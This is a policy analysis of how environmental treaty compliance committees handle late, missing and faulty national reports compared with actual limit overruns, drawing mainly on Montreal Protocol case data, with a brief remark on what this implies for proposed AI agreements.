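# Reporting failures as the main caseload of environmental compliance committees, and what they imply for AI agreements

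## How cases reach a treaty compliance committee

A treaty compliance committee is a small standing body that examines whether states have met their obligations under a treaty. Most large environmental treaties have one. A treaty's Parties are the states bound by it, along with the European Union where it has joined. Some obligations set limits, for example on how much of an ozone-depleting gas a country may consume in a year, and exceeding such a limit is an overrun. Others require Parties to submit annual statistics, emission inventories, plans and notices. A reporting failure is a required submission that is late, missing, incomplete or wrong.

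Most of the evidence on how these committees spend their time comes from four treaties. The Montreal Protocol (1987) phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and since its Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019 it also phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) set emission limits for industrialised countries. The Basel Convention (1989) controls the movement of hazardous waste across borders, and the Paris Agreement (2015) leaves each Party to choose its own climate target. How often their committees deal with reporting failures rather than exceeded limits also matters for artificial intelligence, because some proposed AI agreements would rely on states or developers to declare what models they are training and what computing power they hold.

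### Why treaties rely on self-reporting

The quantities that these treaties limit are known mostly from government statistics. The Montreal Protocol defines a country's consumption of a gas as its production plus its imports minus its exports, and nobody outside the country can calculate this properly without its customs records. None of the four treaties has inspectors with a right of entry. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, the 1992 text of the Montreal non-compliance procedure, allows the committee to gather information in a Party's territory only if that Party invites it.

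According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), some Parties warned before and during the Kigali negotiations against rules on how to design their import licensing systems and report the details. They thought such rules could interfere with national lawmaking. A Party must therefore tell the secretariat that it has a licensing system, but it does not have to show anyone the regulation.

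Some outside evidence exists. The secretariat can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and scientists can measure gases in the air. For one HFC, the measurements imply far larger emissions than the reports account for. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes the treaty's own expert panels as unable to explain the gap in its *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). A global measurement can show that the reports are incomplete, but not which country's report is wrong.

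Reports can also determine the limits. Many of the Montreal limits are percentages of a baseline, the quantity that a Party reported for certain past years. A mistake in the data for a baseline year therefore affects every later limit.

### From filing to decision

Suppose Veldia, an invented country, imports refrigerant gas but makes none. Importers need licences, customs officers record what comes in, and a small government office adds up the year's figures. Veldia must report its 2025 data under the Montreal Protocol by 30 September 2026, nine months after the year ends. The Parties encourage each other to file by 30 June so that the committee has time to use the data.

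The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Protocol, enters the figures in its database, compares them with Veldia's limit and looks for gaps. A blank cell may mean zero or that nobody collected the number, so the secretariat has to write to the Party to find out, and some Parties take months to answer. Developing countries also report to the Multilateral Fund, which helps pay for their phase-out, so the secretariat has a second set of figures to compare. If the two sets disagree and correspondence does not settle which is better, the figure reported under the Protocol stands.

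When the data suggest a breach, or no data arrive, the secretariat can ask Veldia for an explanation. Veldia has three months to reply, or longer if circumstances require. Many matters end there. For example, some apparent overruns left open in 2024 turned out to be permitted uses, in laboratories or in treating goods for quarantine. If Veldia does not reply, or if administrative steps and diplomatic contacts fail to resolve the matter, the secretariat includes it in its report to the Meeting of the Parties, the annual assembly of all members, and informs the compliance committee.

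Another Party could also have complained about Veldia. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10*, a set of changes the Parties agreed in 1998, the secretariat sends a reminder if the accused Party has not replied after three months. The secretariat must pass the complaint to the committee within six months of receiving it, even if the Party has still not replied.

The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee consists of ten Parties elected for two years. It normally meets around July and again shortly before the Meeting of the Parties in October or November. The committee can request more information, invite Veldia to send a representative, and recommend a decision, but the Meeting of the Parties makes any declaration of non-compliance. Veldia may not help draft a recommendation about itself, even if it sits on the committee. If Veldia files its data after 30 September, the secretariat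 cannot process them before the autumn meetings, so the committee takes up any overrun they show at least half a year later, and in slow cases up to two years after the overrun.

The written procedure has only 16 paragraphs, and much of the committee's working method rests on custom and precedent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's primer for new committee members (2024). The system also needs a full committee. In November 2025 the Parties could not agree on a nominee from Eastern Europe, and the committee was unable to meet until an extraordinary meeting of the Parties settled the seat in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026).

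Kyoto added a review step, in which teams of outside specialists examined each industrialised country's reports. If a team listed a problem in its own report as a "question of implementation", the problem went to the committee. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the draft that became the committee's rulebook, divides the committee into two branches. The facilitative branch advises and assists, and the enforcement branch decides whether a country has broken the rules on emissions, reporting or eligibility for carbon trading.

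The enforcement branch follows a court-like timetable. It has three weeks for a preliminary examination, after which the country has ten weeks to answer in writing and may ask for a hearing within a further four. The branch then issues a preliminary finding within four weeks, the country has ten weeks to respond, and the branch makes its final decision within another four. These steps total about 35 weeks, which matches the figure in the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. Disputes over eligibility for carbon trading have shorter limits, totalling about 14 weeks. The branch's decision needs no approval from the Parties' annual meeting. A country can appeal to that meeting only over its emissions target, and only on the ground that the branch denied it due process.

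The Paris Agreement also has expert review. Its reporting system is now fully operational under guidelines finalised in 2018, according to *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) by C2ES, an American climate policy institute. But the Paris committee can open a case about a missing submission itself, without waiting for the reviewers.

| Treaty | Committee founded | Members | Who can start a case | Strongest available response |
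| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | 1992 | 10 Parties | The Party itself, another Party, or the secretariat | Suspension of treaty rights, including a cut-off of supplies of the controlled substance |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 20 individuals, ten in each branch | An expert review team, the Party itself, or another Party | For an overrun, 1.3 tonnes off the next period's allowance per excess tonne, and no selling of allowances |
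| Basel Convention | 2002 | 15 | The Party itself, another Party directly involved, or the secretariat on limited subjects | A cautionary statement from the Conference of the Parties |
| Paris Agreement | 2015, with working rules from 2018 | 12 individuals | The Party itself, or the committee, chiefly over missing submissions | A public finding of fact |

The fourth column lists triggers, meaning the actors or events that can put a case before a committee. Some triggers may go unused. For example, the Basel Convention website lists no case that one Party has brought against another. For years, the Basel secretariat could refer only difficulties with national reporting. The last column shows the most serious possible outcome, though most cases end with a much milder one. All four systems start with assistance, an approach that treaties call facilitative, but Montreal and Kyoto also allow penalties.

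### Five kinds of case

Veldia can get into trouble in five ways. Suppose that its limit for the year is 100 tonnes.

- A late report arrives after the deadline. Veldia files on 20 October instead of 30 September, and its figures are correct.
- A missing report has still not arrived when the Parties come to judge the matter. In November the Meeting of the Parties adopts its annual decision on data reporting, Veldia has sent nothing, and the decision names it.
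- Faulty data are incomplete or wrong. Veldia files on time and reports 90 tonnes, but customs officers have entered one refrigerant blend under the wrong code and the true figure is 97.
- A failure to set up a required system concerns the machinery behind the numbers. Veldia ratifies the Kigali Amendment, which gives it three months from entry into force to begin licensing HFC imports and exports, and its parliament never passes the law.
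- An overrun is a breach of the limit itself. Veldia files a punctual and accurate report showing that it consumed 112 tonnes.

The overrun is the only case in which Veldia has certainly used too much gas, and Veldia's own honest report reveals it. When a report is missing, nobody can tell whether Veldia used too much. The fourth kind is easy to misclassify because the Kigali Amendment requires each Party both to run a licensing system and to notify the secretariat of it. If Veldia has the law in force but forgot to send the notice, the case is a missing submission. Other treaties have counterparts to the licensing system. Kyoto required a national system for estimating emissions, and Basel requires each Party to designate the authorities that handle waste shipments.

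Missing climate plans should be treated separately from missing emissions data. Every Party to the Paris Agreement must submit a nationally determined contribution, a statement of the climate action it intends to take. The Agreement's committee can take up a Party's failure to submit one, but that Party's emissions statistics may still be complete and on file. Because the plan describes only intentions, its absence cannot hide past emissions the way a missing inventory can.

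### How the unit of counting changes the result

A committee's caseload is the set of matters it formally takes up, and its size depends on whether one counts Parties, issues or decisions. The Montreal committee's agenda for July 2025, published by the Ozone Secretariat, included matters left over from earlier years. Eight Parties had overdue data and three had plans to end an overrun, with North Korea in both groups. Reporting failures therefore outnumber overruns when counted by Party, but not when counted by decision, because all eight came from a single decision of the Meeting of the Parties and the three overrun cases rested on four.

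Counting issues gives a different total again, because Djibouti was one Party on that agenda but had three separate problems, with its annual data, its baseline data and its licensing system. In the UNFCCC list of Kyoto cases, Ukraine appears twice under the enforcement branch, so there are more cases than countries, while the facilitative branch has a single entry for "Several Parties".

How long cases last matters as much as how many there are. Seven of those eight Montreal Parties had filed their data by the July meeting, about eight months after the decision that named them, and a report that is merely late can be dealt with in weeks. Overruns last longer. The Parties found Libya in non-compliance in 2015, and although it has since returned within its limits, the committee was still asking it about stocks of old cooling equipment ten years later. A count of new cases per year will therefore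 make reporting failures look dominant, while a count of cases open on a given day gives more weight to long-running overruns.

Libya's case also shows why cases should be classified by the obligation that the Party first breached. By 2025 its file consisted of progress updates and requests for information, so classifying it by the latest correspondence would have made it look like a reporting case.

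Requests to correct a baseline should be counted separately. The Ozone Secretariat does not regard such a request as non-compliance in itself, although eleven of them took up much of the July 2025 meeting. General reviews of reporting should also be left out of the case count. The Basel Convention's *National reporting* describes a committee that classifies how well all Parties meet their annual reporting duty, so a country can be rated poorly without becoming an individual case.

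Late reports are the hardest to count because many never become cases. The annual Montreal decision lists only Parties that have sent nothing by the day it is adopted. Over the past decade, an average of about 20 Parties a year missed the September deadline but filed before that day, so they were not listed. Reporting failures therefore appear several times more common when counted by missed deadlines than by formal decisions.

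## Three explanations for why reporting cases dominate

By most counts, reporting failures make up a large share of compliance committees' work. Scholars disagree about why. Suppose Veldia has sent no data for 2025. Its only ozone officer may have resigned, leaving nobody to add up the customs records. Or the ministry may know that the country exceeded its limit and be reluctant to report the figure. Or Veldia may have several problems complying with the treaty, and the committee has heard about the missing report only because a blank row in a database is easy to spot. Each possibility corresponds to a general explanation of the caseload.

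### The managerial explanation

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally try to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could prove this, because it is unclear, for example, how a tally would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they give reasons for finding it plausible. Governments do not reconsider every week whether a treaty is worth keeping. Once a rule exists, officials follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to argue for it. States also help write the treaties they join, so the terms usually suit them reasonably well.

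If most states mean to comply, their failures need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes offer three. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so governments can disagree in good faith about what it requires. Some governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. And large economic changes take time, so compliance measured early in a treaty's life can look worse than it will turn out to be.

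Weak capacity is the most relevant of these to reporting. Any government can obey the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing. An environmental treaty usually aims to change what private firms and individuals do, so a government needs laws, regulations, technical knowledge and enough officials to apply them. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting gases at the time. A group of experts concluded that most of the countries that had not reported were developing countries unable to do so without technical help.

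Chayes and Chayes also note that some governments fail to report because they give it a low priority. This fits the rest of their argument less well, because a government that could hire a clerk but doesn't has made a choice. They think other Parties tolerate such lapses as "technical" when reporting is not central to the treaty, much as police tolerate driving slightly above the speed limit. Under the Montreal Protocol, where accurate data were essential, the Parties and the secretariat pushed harder for reports and had some success.

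Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend money and training for weak administrations, and better ways to settle disputes about what the rules mean. They also recommend persuasion, in which other Parties ask a government to explain itself and deal with its excuses one at a time, until it must either comply or openly defy the treaty. The Soviet Union maintained for years that its radar at Krasnoyarsk was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted that the radar breached the treaty limiting missile defences and agreed to eliminate it. Chayes and Chayes accept that deliberate violations happen, but they think such violations are rare and that patient questioning can bring them to light. They developed the argument in their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

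### The enforcement explanation

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has had little to do with it, but they object to the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The record of compliance therefore has a selection problem, because it covers only the treaties that states chose to make, most of which may have required little of them.

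They illustrate it with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both counts are low, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, which counting mistakes would not reveal.

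A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe the world without the treaty. Downs and colleagues judged the Montreal Protocol to be shallow, partly because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. But they were writing in 1996, when the protocol's strictest limits were only starting to apply.

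Their model shows why deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each could gain in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get deeper this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. If one state cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

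where G is the one-period gain from cheating, L is the cheat's loss in each period of punishment, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. With δ at 0.95, the value they use, two periods of punishment outweigh a gain of up to about 1.85 times L, and permanent punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19 times L. In their example, two periods are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs.

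The argument implies that governments may fail to report for different reasons under different treaties. If a limit requires little change, a government has little to hide, so an innocent explanation is plausible. If the limit is expensive to meet, withholding data could be an easy way to cheat, especially if the only consequence is a reminder.

A government can also file a false report on time, and a committee that looks only for missing reports won't catch it. Downs and colleagues expect selection to distort the record of violations less than the record of treaties, so they look at what violators did. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

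Undetected overruns are a concern in environmental treaties too. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that up to the end of 1995 neither the Parties nor the secretariat had formally challenged the accuracy of any Party's data, and the committee had not tried to check any. In 2019 the secretariat prepared a paper on illegal production and trade that identified potential gaps in the non-compliance procedure. The Parties have been discussing these issues since 2020, according to the *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) by EIA, an environmental campaign group.

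A low number of overrun cases is therefore hard to interpret. It could mean that states comply willingly, that the committee misses violations, or that states comply because they fear exposure. Victor makes a similar point about unused procedures, which may be useless or may deter violations so well that nobody needs to use them.

The two schools even disagree about a case that both regard as a success. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Monitoring was difficult, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard, and compliance rose to nearly 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily check the tanks and that the oil companies had stopped siding with the shipping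 industry. Downs and colleagues think it mattered more that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because easier checking and stronger penalties arrived together, it is impossible to tell from this case which of them raised compliance.

### The institutional explanation

The institutional explanation concerns which failures reach a committee, whereas the other two concern why states fail. It draws mainly on legal work about the design of compliance procedures. Handl's *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* treats the way a review starts and the committee's jurisdiction as typical features of such procedures. Oberthür and Northrop's *Towards an Effective Mechanism to Facilitate Implementation and Promote Compliance* (2018) likewise counts the scope of the mandate and the ways of starting a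 case among the main choices that faced the Paris negotiators. A committee's purpose also matters. C2ES's *Elaborating the Paris Agreement* (2017) distinguishes solving a Party's problems, holding it to account and deterring violations. A committee set up to solve a Party's problems may take a case before any breach has occurred.

The early Montreal record shows how such rules can affect the caseload. Victor counted the lines that the reports of the committee's first 12 meetings devoted to data reporting and to other matters. Data reporting took up most of the early reports. The secretariat was already compiling everyone's figures, so it could easily list the Parties that had sent none, and nearly every meeting began with the secretariat's review of the data. The Ozone Secretariat's agenda for July 2025 still placed a presentation on the data directly after the procedural items. Parties that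 had difficulties with the phase-outs raised them with the early committee themselves, often because they wanted more time or money. A Party that had exceeded its limit and wanted nothing from the committee had no such reason to come forward.

A missed reporting deadline is also the easiest breach to prove, because the committee only has to check whether the report arrived on time. To prove that a country exceeded a limit, the committee needs a figure to compare with the limit and must rule out permitted uses. Proving that a report is false is harder still, because the evidence is usually inside the country concerned.

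Other states could bring cases that the secretariat misses, but they rarely do. According to *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024), states have brought cases against each other before only three environmental committees. Nine of the twelve cases were between neighbours under the Espoo Convention, which requires countries to assess cross-border environmental effects. A dam or reactor near a border gives a particular country a reason to complain, whereas the harm from an extra tonne of refrigerant is small and spread across all countries. A government that complains also risks scrutiny of its own record.

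The one such case under the Kyoto Protocol was about reporting. In 2006 South Africa, acting for a large group of developing countries, complained that several Parties had not submitted progress reports six months after the deadline. Kyoto's emission limits did not apply until 2008, so no Party could yet have exceeded them.

The law may sometimes determine which kinds of cases a committee can hear. The Climate Law and Governance Initiative argues that compliance, in the legal sense, concerns only binding duties, and that the binding duties in the Paris Agreement are procedural. A committee confined to those duties would hear only procedural failures, whatever happened to emissions. Parties also have more opportunities to fail at reporting, because every Party has to report each year but only a Party near its limit is likely to exceed it. In 1994, 51 developing countries had not yet supplied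 their baseline data under the Montreal Protocol, though most developing countries did not yet face strict limits.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that states write the mandates. The lawyer Patrick Széll chaired the group that designed the Montreal procedure, and Victor reports Széll's view that supervision tends to be weaker where obligations are stricter. Victor agrees, and attributes the weak procedure mostly to countries that were unsure whether they could meet the limits. A managerial scholar could say that these countries doubted their own capacity, and an enforcement scholar could say that they wanted to avoid punishment. The mandate may explain which cases the committee hears, but not why governments wanted such a committee. The explanations are also compatible. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* attributes most non-compliance to capacity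 problems, and also shows that little of it reaches committees through complaints by other states.

### Four questions for the treaty records

The explanations lead to different expectations on four points that the records of the four treaties can test.

| Question | If the managerial view is right | If the enforcement view is right | If the institutional view is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
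| What do late data show once they arrive? | Mostly figures within the limit, and honest errors in both directions | More overruns than in punctual reports, especially under costly limits | No particular pattern |
| Does assistance work? | Reporting improves after money and training, and stays better | Reporting improves mainly when silence has a cost | Reporting may improve, but the committee still hears mainly what is easy to prove |
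| Does outside measurement find hidden overruns? | Few, and mostly where governments cannot control private firms | Many, where limits are costly and detection is unlikely | Possibly, but they seldom become cases |
| Does the caseload change with the mandate? | Little, because the same weak administrations struggle everywhere | Mainly if the new powers improve detection or punishment | Sharply |

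Late data are weaker evidence than they seem. If a late report shows consumption within the limit, the government that supplied the figures may have used the delay to adjust them. A late report that shows an overrun is also ambiguous, because an office that lacks the capacity to count imports may also lack the capacity to control them. The most useful comparison is between late and punctual reporters with similar resources and limits.

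The effects of assistance are difficult to separate from those of pressure, since money is also an incentive. Victor describes how the Montreal committee recommended ending Mauritania's eligibility for funding because it had persistently failed to supply baseline data, and the data arrived within days. Mauritania could evidently produce the figures once it had a strong enough reason. But the rule that made funding depend on baseline data applied only after a country had received administrative help, so that earlier help may have made the quick response possible. Cases of unconditional aid, or of threats against countries that had received no help, would better separate the two effects. Some wealthy Parties also report late. Italy had severe bureaucratic trouble preparing its data, which more money from abroad would probably not have solved.

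Outside measurements can reveal a hidden overrun, but not whether the government knew about it. American customs officers found import papers that described newly made chemicals as recycled, and in such a case the importer has deceived the state as well as the treaty's other members. Even a capable state can miss a lot. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from the United States and West Germany, although both countries had strong reasons to control such exports. A hidden overrun supports the enforcement view only if there is also some sign that officials knew of it or chose not to look.

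The effect of a committee's mandate is easy to confuse with the effect of the obligations in force at the time. The Montreal committee's written procedure did not change between 1993 and 1995, but its work shifted towards the phase-outs as the limits began to apply, so triggers alone cannot explain its caseload. Comparing treaties is more informative, because many of the same governments, with the same administrative strengths and weaknesses, answer to committees with very different powers.

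## Montreal Protocol: do missing and faulty data hide overruns?

The Montreal Protocol is a good place to check what late reports contain, because almost every country files the same kinds of annual figures and the secretariat compares them with limits. In the most recent rounds, most of the missing reports, once filed, showed consumption within the limits. Inaccurate reports are more worrying because the secretariat queries figures that are too high, while an understated figure looks like compliance.

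### Ten years of missed deadlines

In 2025 the Ozone Secretariat analysed the compliance committee's 20 meetings from July 2015 to October 2024. In that period the Meeting of the Parties declared only five Parties in breach of their limits on production or consumption. Late reporting was far more common, according to the secretariat's yearly counts. The table's fifth column is the third minus the fourth.

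| Data for | Reports due | Missed the 30 September deadline | Filed late, but before the annual decision | Still missing at the decision | Forms with blank cells | Importers not naming source countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 197 | 28 | 26 | 2 | 32 | 109 |
| 2016 | 197 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 23 | 105 |
| 2017 | 197 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 106 |
| 2018 | 197 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 17 | 102 |
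| 2019 | 198 | 22 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 84 |
| 2020 | 198 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 15 | 87 |
| 2021 | 198 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 2022 | 198 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 79 |
| 2023 | 198 | 35 | 29 | 6 | 15 | 79 |

Over these nine years, Parties owed 1,778 annual reports and missed the deadline for 199 of them, about 11 percent. In 179 of those cases, the data arrived before the Meeting of the Parties adopted its annual decision on reporting, leaving only 20 to be named in the decisions.

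The other 179 received no finding because the decision names only Parties whose data are still missing when the Meeting adopts it, usually in October or early November. A Party that files a month late therefore has the same formal record as one that files in March. In ten years the committee never asked a Party to send a representative to explain a late report.

The Parties became slightly stricter about late reporting in 2025. Earlier draft decisions had put the number of reporting Parties in square brackets so that delegates could update it during the meeting. Legal advisers disliked this practice, and the committee set a cut-off of 31 October, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of the committee's autumn 2025 session. The Comoros filed after that date, apologised for a miscommunication and asked the Meeting to remove its name from the list of non-reporting Parties, but the name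 stayed on, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The cut-off still gave late filers a month beyond the treaty's own deadline.

Other reports arrived on time but with gaps. Blank cells became less common after 2019, when the secretariat introduced an online form with a prompt to confirm that a blank means zero. Every Party that left blanks in the past decade eventually confirmed that they meant zero, although these confirmations came from the same governments that had left the blanks. About 25 developing countries a year also use the wrong form, which was designed for the Multilateral Fund and omits some of the data that the Protocol requires.

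The secretariat did not name the countries behind the five overruns, but Libya, Kazakhstan and North Korea must be among them, since the Parties adopted decisions on their overruns in 2015, 2017 and 2020. More importantly, the count cannot include breaches of the HFC limits for most developing countries. Those limits began only in 2024, so the first data that could show a breach arrived after the period closed. The secretariat suggested that a later analysis should cover years in which those limits apply.

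### What the late reports contained

The last two annual decisions listed 12 cases of missing data, involving 11 Parties, and the committee's records give the outcome of each. Eight Parties had failed to supply some or all of their data for 2023. Six of them (Azerbaijan, Djibouti, Guinea, Iceland, Mali and San Marino) later filed figures within their limits. North Korea's figures showed an overrun. Côte d'Ivoire had left out only its HFC data, which it supplied in time for the committee's autumn 2025 session. It had no HFC limit in 2023.

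The next decision named four Parties for missing 2024 data. The Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe later filed, and all three were within their limits. Armenia had still sent no data when the committee met in July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of that meeting. Across both years, the Party proved to be within its limits in nine of the 12 cases and over them in one. Iceland, a rich country, was on both lists, so lack of money cannot explain every missing report.

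The 2023 result was an easy test for developing countries because no HFC limit applied to them yet. Mali's late report for 2023 was within the limits. But when it filed its 2024 data in May 2025, more than four months early, it reported more than four times its new HFC limit.

Two of the Parties that filed late, but early enough to stay off the list, had exceeded their limits. Tajikistan sent its 2023 data on 28 October 2024, four weeks late but just in time to avoid a finding. The data showed an overrun of about 8 percent, but the secretariat did not write to the government about it until July 2025, and the Parties declared the breach that November. The secretariat's presentation to the committee's autumn 2025 session listed Cabo Verde among 13 Parties whose 2024 data were still missing. Cabo Verde filed before the cut-off, so the decision did not name it. Its report showed HFC consumption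 of 108,546 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect, against a limit of 38,791. By July 2026 it had not answered a letter or a reminder.

The list of named Parties was a poor guide to who had used too much gas. Three of the four named for 2024 were within their limits, while one that was not named, because it reported just before the cut-off, had reported using nearly three times its limit.

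It is harder to say whether late filers exceed their limits more often than punctual ones. The two overruns for 2023 that reached the committee, by North Korea and Tajikistan, both came from the 35 of 198 Parties that had missed the deadline. That fits the enforcement explanation, but two cases are very few, and the pattern did not hold for 2024. In July 2026, six Parties with known filing dates still had an overrun on record for that year, and only one of them, Cabo Verde, had filed late. One in six is close to the share of all Parties that missed the deadline that year (28 of 198).

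Armenia is the one remaining case in which a missing report could be hiding an overrun. Since 2024 it has been asking for a higher HFC baseline because, it says, its original figures left out many imports. The change would raise the baseline by 266,218 tonnes, or 56 percent. If Armenia is right about its past consumption, an accurate report for 2024 could well show consumption above its current limit. Armenia would then have a reason to wait for the new baseline before reporting, though nothing in the committee's record shows that this is why it has not filed. Some committee members warned against assuming anything about Armenia's compliance before the data arrive.

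### Corrections that remove a breach

Many apparent overruns disappear when the Party revises its data. The Ozone Secretariat's July 2026 report covers 16 Parties whose 2024 figures had indicated a possible breach.

| Position in July 2026 | Parties |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected data were within the limit | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia |
| A revised baseline confirmed compliance | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco |
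| Baseline request or explanation still open | Guinea, Mali |
| The Party admitted the overrun and filed a plan to end it | Israel, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
| The overrun stood and the Party had no current plan | North Korea, Tajikistan |
| No reply to the secretariat | Cabo Verde |
| Deferred under a rule for baselines affected by the pandemic | Saint Lucia |

In half of these cases, the breach disappeared because a figure was revised. Zambia's case is the best documented. In May 2025 it reported HFC consumption of 1,166,837 tonnes for 2024, against a limit of 699,513. The secretariat queried this in July, and in October Zambia blamed a typing error. The new figure it sent on 31 October, 857,857, was still over the limit, and a week later the Parties declared Zambia in breach. In March 2026 the government gave another explanation, that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice,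 once as mixtures and once as their separate ingredients. Its third set of figures fell within the limit, and the committee closed the case.

Double counting is a plausible explanation, even though Zambia's three figures and two explanations might look like a search for an acceptable answer. The Multilateral Fund's staff had already found that Parties report HFCs sometimes as pure gases, sometimes as blends and sometimes as both. Zambia also checked its final figures against records from its revenue authority and its statistics agency, which are separate offices but part of the same government.

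The secretariat could check Zambia's corrected import figures more independently by comparing them with what other countries said they had shipped there. Exporting countries named the destination of 99 percent of the exports they reported for 2024. The figures would not match exactly, since a cargo can leave in December and arrive in January, but a large discrepancy would be informative. The committee's account of the case does not mention such a comparison.

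The rules make this kind of correction easy. A Party only has to supply an explanatory note to change an ordinary year's data. To change a baseline, it has to identify the faulty years, explain why the old figures are wrong and the new ones right, and provide documents such as licences, customs papers or survey reports. A government that has exceeded its limit can lower its reported consumption for the year with less proof than it would need to raise the limit.

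Repeated corrections are hard to interpret. Eritrea and Zambia both appeared to exceed their limits again in 2025, and both again filed corrections that brought them back under. An office that counts blends twice will probably do so every year until somebody changes its method, but a government that has learned that a correction ends the matter would leave the same record.

The direction of the corrections is weak evidence of whether Parties report honestly, because the secretariat queries Parties whose figures are above the limit. Even if honest mistakes are equally common in both directions, it will mostly find the ones that made consumption look too high. A Party that left out a third of its imports would appear to comply, and nobody would ask it for a correction.

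Some cross-checks catch such omissions. The Multilateral Fund's staff reported three discrepancies between the Fund's figures and the Protocol data at one meeting and seven at another. The secretariat acknowledges that some errors would have gone unnoticed without this second set of figures. Comparing imports with exports could catch others, but Parties do not have to name their trading partners, and 79 importers did not name theirs for 2023. In 2026 the secretariat offered 71 exporting countries a summary of what importers said they had bought from them, and only 25 asked for it.

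### When a correction also moves the limit

A baseline correction is more consequential, because it changes the limit for every later year. For most developing countries the HFC baseline has two parts. The first is average HFC consumption in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The second comes from hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of refrigerants that the Protocol is also phasing out:

B = (H₂₀₂₀ + H₂₀₂₁ + H₂₀₂₂) / 3 + 0.65 × C

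Here H is HFC consumption in each year and C is the country's HCFC baseline, the average for 2009 and 2010, both in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. In Guinea's revised figures, HFC consumption averages 1,779,953 tonnes over the three years. The HCFC baseline is 29,231.5 tonnes, and 65 percent of that is about 19,000. Adding the two gives an HFC baseline of 1,798,953 tonnes, one tonne below the figure in the committee's record. In 2024 the limit equaled the HFC baseline.

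Nigeria's revision was the largest increase that the Parties approved in 2025:

| Nigeria's HFC consumption, tonnes CO2-equivalent | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original report | 2,620,048 | 8,381,305 | 17,374,682 | 9,458,678 |
| Revised report | 13,305,145 | 19,884,612 | 24,582,158 | 19,257,305 |

The average roughly doubled, from 9.46 to 19.26 million tonnes. The HCFC part of the formula stayed the same, so Nigeria's 2024 limit rose by the full difference of about 9.8 million tonnes. When the limit later falls to half the baseline, the correction will still add 4.9 million tonnes a year. The Parties approved Nigeria's request and ten others in November 2025, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) confirms that the Meeting adopted all nine decisions the committee had proposed.

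Nigeria had a reasonable explanation. It set up its licensing system only in January 2021, and customs officers could not enforce it because they had no separate codes for HFCs and their blends. The agency that issues permits supplied a list of imports but withheld the customs data as confidential, so the government used information from users of the gases to estimate consumption. The committee at first found the evidence insufficient. Nigeria then produced invoices covering all the proposed changes, and the committee accepted them.

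Between July 2025 and July 2026 the committee considered 17 requests to revise HFC baselines. Thirteen asked for an increase and three for a decrease. The committee deferred the other, from South Africa, without recording which change it sought. A higher baseline raises a Party's limit and may also bring it more money, because the Multilateral Fund uses baseline data when it approves projects and assesses funding. Parties therefore have a motive to seek increases, but honest errors would also produce more requests for increases than decreases. Many governments lacked customs codes or working licensing systems in the baseline years, and offices with those problems are more likely to miss imports than to invent them.

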